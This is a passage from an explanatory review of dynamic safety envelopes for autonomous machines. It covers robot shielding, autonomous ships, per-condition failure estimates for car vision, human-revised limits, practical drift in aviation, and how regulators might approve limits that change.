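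Saffre and colleagues also tried leaving out cells where the missing person was unlikely to be, such as those with a probability below 1 in 1,000. The robots then completed more trips but sometimes came closer to people than intended. The researchers do not recommend this version because it offers less protection. For the same reason, they consider reliable location data more useful than precise data. A robot can work safely if a worker is almost certainly at least 8 metres away, but not if there is an 85 per cent chance that the worker is exactly 10 metres to the south.

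### Assembling a shield at each step

A shield blocks a controller's unsafe actions and normally has its safety requirement built in. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) wanted a shield for a robot whose safety requirement changes as it moves and discovers obstacles. The robot can see 1 unit in each direction. On the coarsest of the three grids they tried, the visible square has 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements.

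Nobody could compute a shield for each arrangement. The researchers instead compute one shield per cell in advance, each of which protects against an obstacle in that cell alone. During operation, the software combines them:

1. The sensors show which cells contain obstacles.
2. The software takes the shields for those cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.
3. It looks for states in which no action is left, marks them as unsafe, and removes every action that could lead to them.
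4. It repeats step 3 until every remaining state has at least one allowed action.

Step 3 is necessary because the shields can conflict. If one obstacle is ahead to the left and another is ahead to the right, the first shield allows only a right turn and the second only a left turn. No action satisfies both shields, so the robot must never get into this position.

Step 2 never discards an action the robot could have used safely, because an action that is unsafe with one obstacle present is still unsafe with several. The combined shield is therefore as permissive as one computed from scratch on the same grid. It is also faster to compute, since the software can ignore the actions the single-cell shields have already ruled out.

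The robot needs a new shield after each move, and it must not arrive in a state that the new shield cannot handle. The software therefore treats everything beyond the visible square as an obstacle. This restricts the robot only slightly, because distant obstacles hardly affect what it can safely do next.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on 70 random navigation tasks for each grid, and the robot never hit anything. Preparing the shields took minutes, and adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. Adapting a shield was almost always faster than recomputing it, and up to five times faster on the finest grid.

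The method may still be too slow, because the robot model assumes a new decision every tenth of a second. A real robot with these computing times would have to pause between moves. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, and the method does not yet handle moving obstacles.

### A ship outside its operational design domain

The dynamic shield can adapt to any arrangement of obstacles because its designers allowed for all of them. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, address conditions that nobody planned for. They simulated an autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessel. Its software classifies each situation by how many vessels of each type are nearby and whether a collision could happen soon. It uses its observations to keep updating the probability that each situation leads to another or to a failure.

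The software uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations. If the chance exceeds a limit, the software finds the situation that exceeds the limit by the most, blocks it and calculates again. It may block up to four situations. When the ship encounters a blocked situation, it makes a crash stop.

In tests of 20 variants with disturbances such as faster vessels, the original controller broke at least one requirement in each one, while the adapted controller met every requirement in 14. In the other six, the chance of a near-collision was still too high.

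However, the requirements were very lax. The chance of a near-collision within 50 situations only had to be below 95 per cent, so a ship that had a near-collision in one of every 18 situations would pass. The model also assumes that a ship in a blocked situation stays there for ever and cannot fail. Part of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that a crash stop always works, which may not be true with another vessel close behind.

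### Failure rates for each situation

An overall failure rate can hide the conditions in which a machine is worst. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe software that keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. They tested it with a neural network that detects objects in photographs taken from cars. The estimated chance of detecting a person is

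(people detected + 1) / (people present + 2),

which starts at 50 per cent when there are no data and moves towards the observed rate as they accumulate. A second number, 2/(people present + 2), shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Situation | People present | Detected | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
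| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show the problem in fog. The fog estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 10 to 44 per cent. The maker could keep the car out of fog at dawn and dusk, or first collect more data in those conditions.

The software may be unable to determine which situation the car is in. If it estimates an 80 per cent chance of fog and then fails to detect a person, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather.

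Wrong labels do more damage. If the software labelled 1 per cent of the clear daytime cases as fog, the fog estimate would double to about 50 per cent. By Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty would also fall from 0.083 to 0.03, so the wrong estimate would look better supported. They nevertheless conclude that mislabelling mostly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false confidence.

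The method also never discounts old data. Suppose the camera gets dirty and the car begins to detect only 40 per cent of people in clear daylight. After the car encounters 1,000 more people, the estimate would still be 60 per cent. And if nobody has defined a situation, such as smoke from a wildfire, the software records failures in that situation under a different one.

### Limits that people revise

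People can also adjust an envelope, but more slowly than a machine can. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, starts from the problem that requiring a person to approve every decision removes much of the reason for using fast software. A provable envelope such as RSS avoids this problem, but only where engineers fully understand the dynamics. A circuit breaker, such as the rule that halts trading when a share price moves too far, doesn't require this understanding but gives a much weaker guarantee.

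Manheim proposes something in between. Human overseers set rough limits, the machine acts freely within them, and software monitors for signs that the context has changed. The overseers review the limits only when the software detects such a sign or when they see a reason to.

The example is software that bans propaganda accounts and learns from the accounts it has banned. An attacker could create fake accounts that the software correctly bans but that teach it to ban the attacker's opponents. If a monitor detects a sudden change in how the banned accounts behave, the software can stop, or stop learning from the new cases, until someone has reviewed them. The overseers can also require human review for certain types of account.

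Manheim suggests that a regulator or an industry consortium could set the limits instead of the company that runs the software. He calls the idea a stopgap and knew of no such system in 2018. It works only if harm develops slowly enough for people to respond, and a driverless car that meets an unfamiliar hazard cannot wait for people to adjust its limits. A gradual attack, meanwhile, might never trigger the monitor.

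### Safety indicators and practical drift

An envelope can also grow without anyone deciding that the machine should take more risk. Operators relax a safeguard to save time, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. Aviation engineers call this *practical drift*. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose to detect it through *dynamic assurance*, which links measurements from operation to the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe.

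Their links are *safety indicators*, each a measurement with a threshold, such as "no more than two failures in ten taxi runs". Engineers use the measurements to recalculate the risk, and change the system or the argument if the two no longer agree. They do this between missions and over the life of a fleet, so it is much slower than a shield.

In one worked example, a neural network helps an aircraft taxi along the centre of a wet runway at dusk. One safeguard, which switches the network off when the aircraft strays too far from the centre, worked in 24 of 32 tests. To clear the runway sooner, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. The safeguard then fails in four of the next ten runs, judged by the original standard.

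Denney and Pai combine the old and new results, which lowers the safeguard's estimated reliability from 75 to 71 per cent. They also raise their estimate of how often runway markings are obscured. The chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi runs, which is 1.49 times the approved level, but its official risk category stays the same.

If the operators also delay emergency braking, the chance of an accident rises to about 24 in 100,000 per taxi run, roughly 15 times the approved level. Even then, 1,000 runs have a 79 per cent chance of passing without an accident, so the operators could easily conclude that their changes were harmless.

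But the indicator in the example would also give many false alarms. A safeguard that still works 75 per cent of the time has about a 47 per cent chance of failing at least three times in ten uses. Four failures are therefore a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that anything has changed.

### Outside the envelope, or the wrong envelope

A machine has to interpret its monitors' readings before it adjusts its limits. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that a monitor can detect that a car no longer slows as quickly as it should, but cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether. They call for methods to distinguish a system that has left its envelope from one whose envelope is based on a wrong model. Existing monitors and detectors of unusual data were not designed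 to make this distinction.

Suppose a car's envelope assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared on dry roads and 4 on wet ones. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 33 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one. If it can brake at only 4 on a road that looks dry, the road may be wetter than it looks. In that case, the car has left its dry-road envelope and should use the wet-road limit until conditions improve.

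But perhaps the tyres have hardened and lost a third of their grip on every surface. In that case, the model and both limits are wrong. If the software attributes the lost grip to the road, the car will still use the 50-metre limit the next time it rains. It will need 75 metres to stop, and it will hit a stationary obstacle 50 metres away at about 42 km/h.

One braking test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The car could test its brakes again on a road known to be dry, or compare its results with those of other cars on the same stretch. Until the cause is clear, it should use the limits that are safe under both explanations, which are 50 metres on a dry road and 75 metres on a wet one.

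Leahy and colleagues also consider machines that update their own verification, for example by running new simulations when conditions change. Somebody would then have to verify the verification software, which may share the machine's mistaken model. In this example, a simulation based on good tyres would show the 50-metre limit to be safe every time.

### Approving limits that change

A regulator who approves a machine with fixed limits knows what it is allowed to do, but if the machine can change its limits, the regulator has to consider every value they might take or trust the software that chooses them. Denney and Pai distrust systems that trade safety against performance while they run, because such trades can start practical drift. They want the safety case to cover a design that allows for the worst credible outcome.

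*Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019) argues that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost. Under RSS, a car that must always allow for patches of ice has to keep a 440-metre gap, which supports this argument.

Schneider and colleagues propose a compromise in which adaptive software sets the everyday limits and a simple, conventional layer underneath is responsible for safety. The compromise works well if the adaptive software only makes the machine more cautious, but it cannot also deliver the gain in performance. If the bottom layer enforces a gap of 440 metres, the car must keep that gap whatever the adaptive software calculates. If it enforces only 39 metres, the adaptive software is all that protects the car on ice, so that software needs as much assurance as the bottom layer would have needed.

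Regulators could approve a fixed list of limits and the rule for choosing between them. The tractor certificates work this way, and so would separate following distances for dry, wet, snowy and icy roads. A regulator cannot inspect 2⁴⁰⁰ shields, but could check the proof that the method for combining them is correct. Approving a neural network that can choose any following distance would be much harder, because there is no list or proof to check.

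### Whether widening needs more evidence than narrowing

Suppose avoiding a certain junction costs $100 per trip in delays, and a crash there costs $1 million. Using the junction is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one crash per 10,000 trips. This threshold is the same for opening the junction and for closing it, but the two decisions need very different evidence.

Engineers need about 30,000 trips without a crash to show, by the zero-failure rule, that the crash rate is below the threshold. Much less evidence can justify closing the junction. If the rate were exactly at the threshold, the chance of a crash in the first 100 trips would be only 1 per cent, so one crash that early is strong evidence that the junction is too dangerous. A near miss may justify closing it while engineers investigate.

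This argument holds only if narrowing the envelope is harmless, but a cautious response can be dangerous. Robotaxis, for example, have stopped in front of fire engines as a precaution. The machine therefore needs a response that engineers have already shown to be safe in the situation where it will be used. A crash stop in a busy shipping lane may not meet that requirement.

Narrowing the envelope can also be hard to reverse. If a maker keeps its cars out of fog at dawn, the record of 22 people never grows, and the restriction stays in place for lack of data. Makers can avoid this by running the detector in *shadow mode*, where it processes images while a person or another system drives. Herd and colleagues designed their method partly for such data. Shadow mode shows whether the detector would have missed a pedestrian, but not how the pedestrian would have reacted to the car's driving.

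Returning to an approved limit requires less evidence than going beyond every approved limit. When a wet road dries, a car that returns to its dry-road following distance needs evidence only that the road is dry, because engineers have already tested that distance. Following more closely than any approved distance allows requires new evidence that the shorter distance is safe, and 100 trips without a crash are far too few to show this. It seems reasonable to let a machine return to approved limits automatically, provided that it can recognise the conditions reliably, and to leave any further widening to people.
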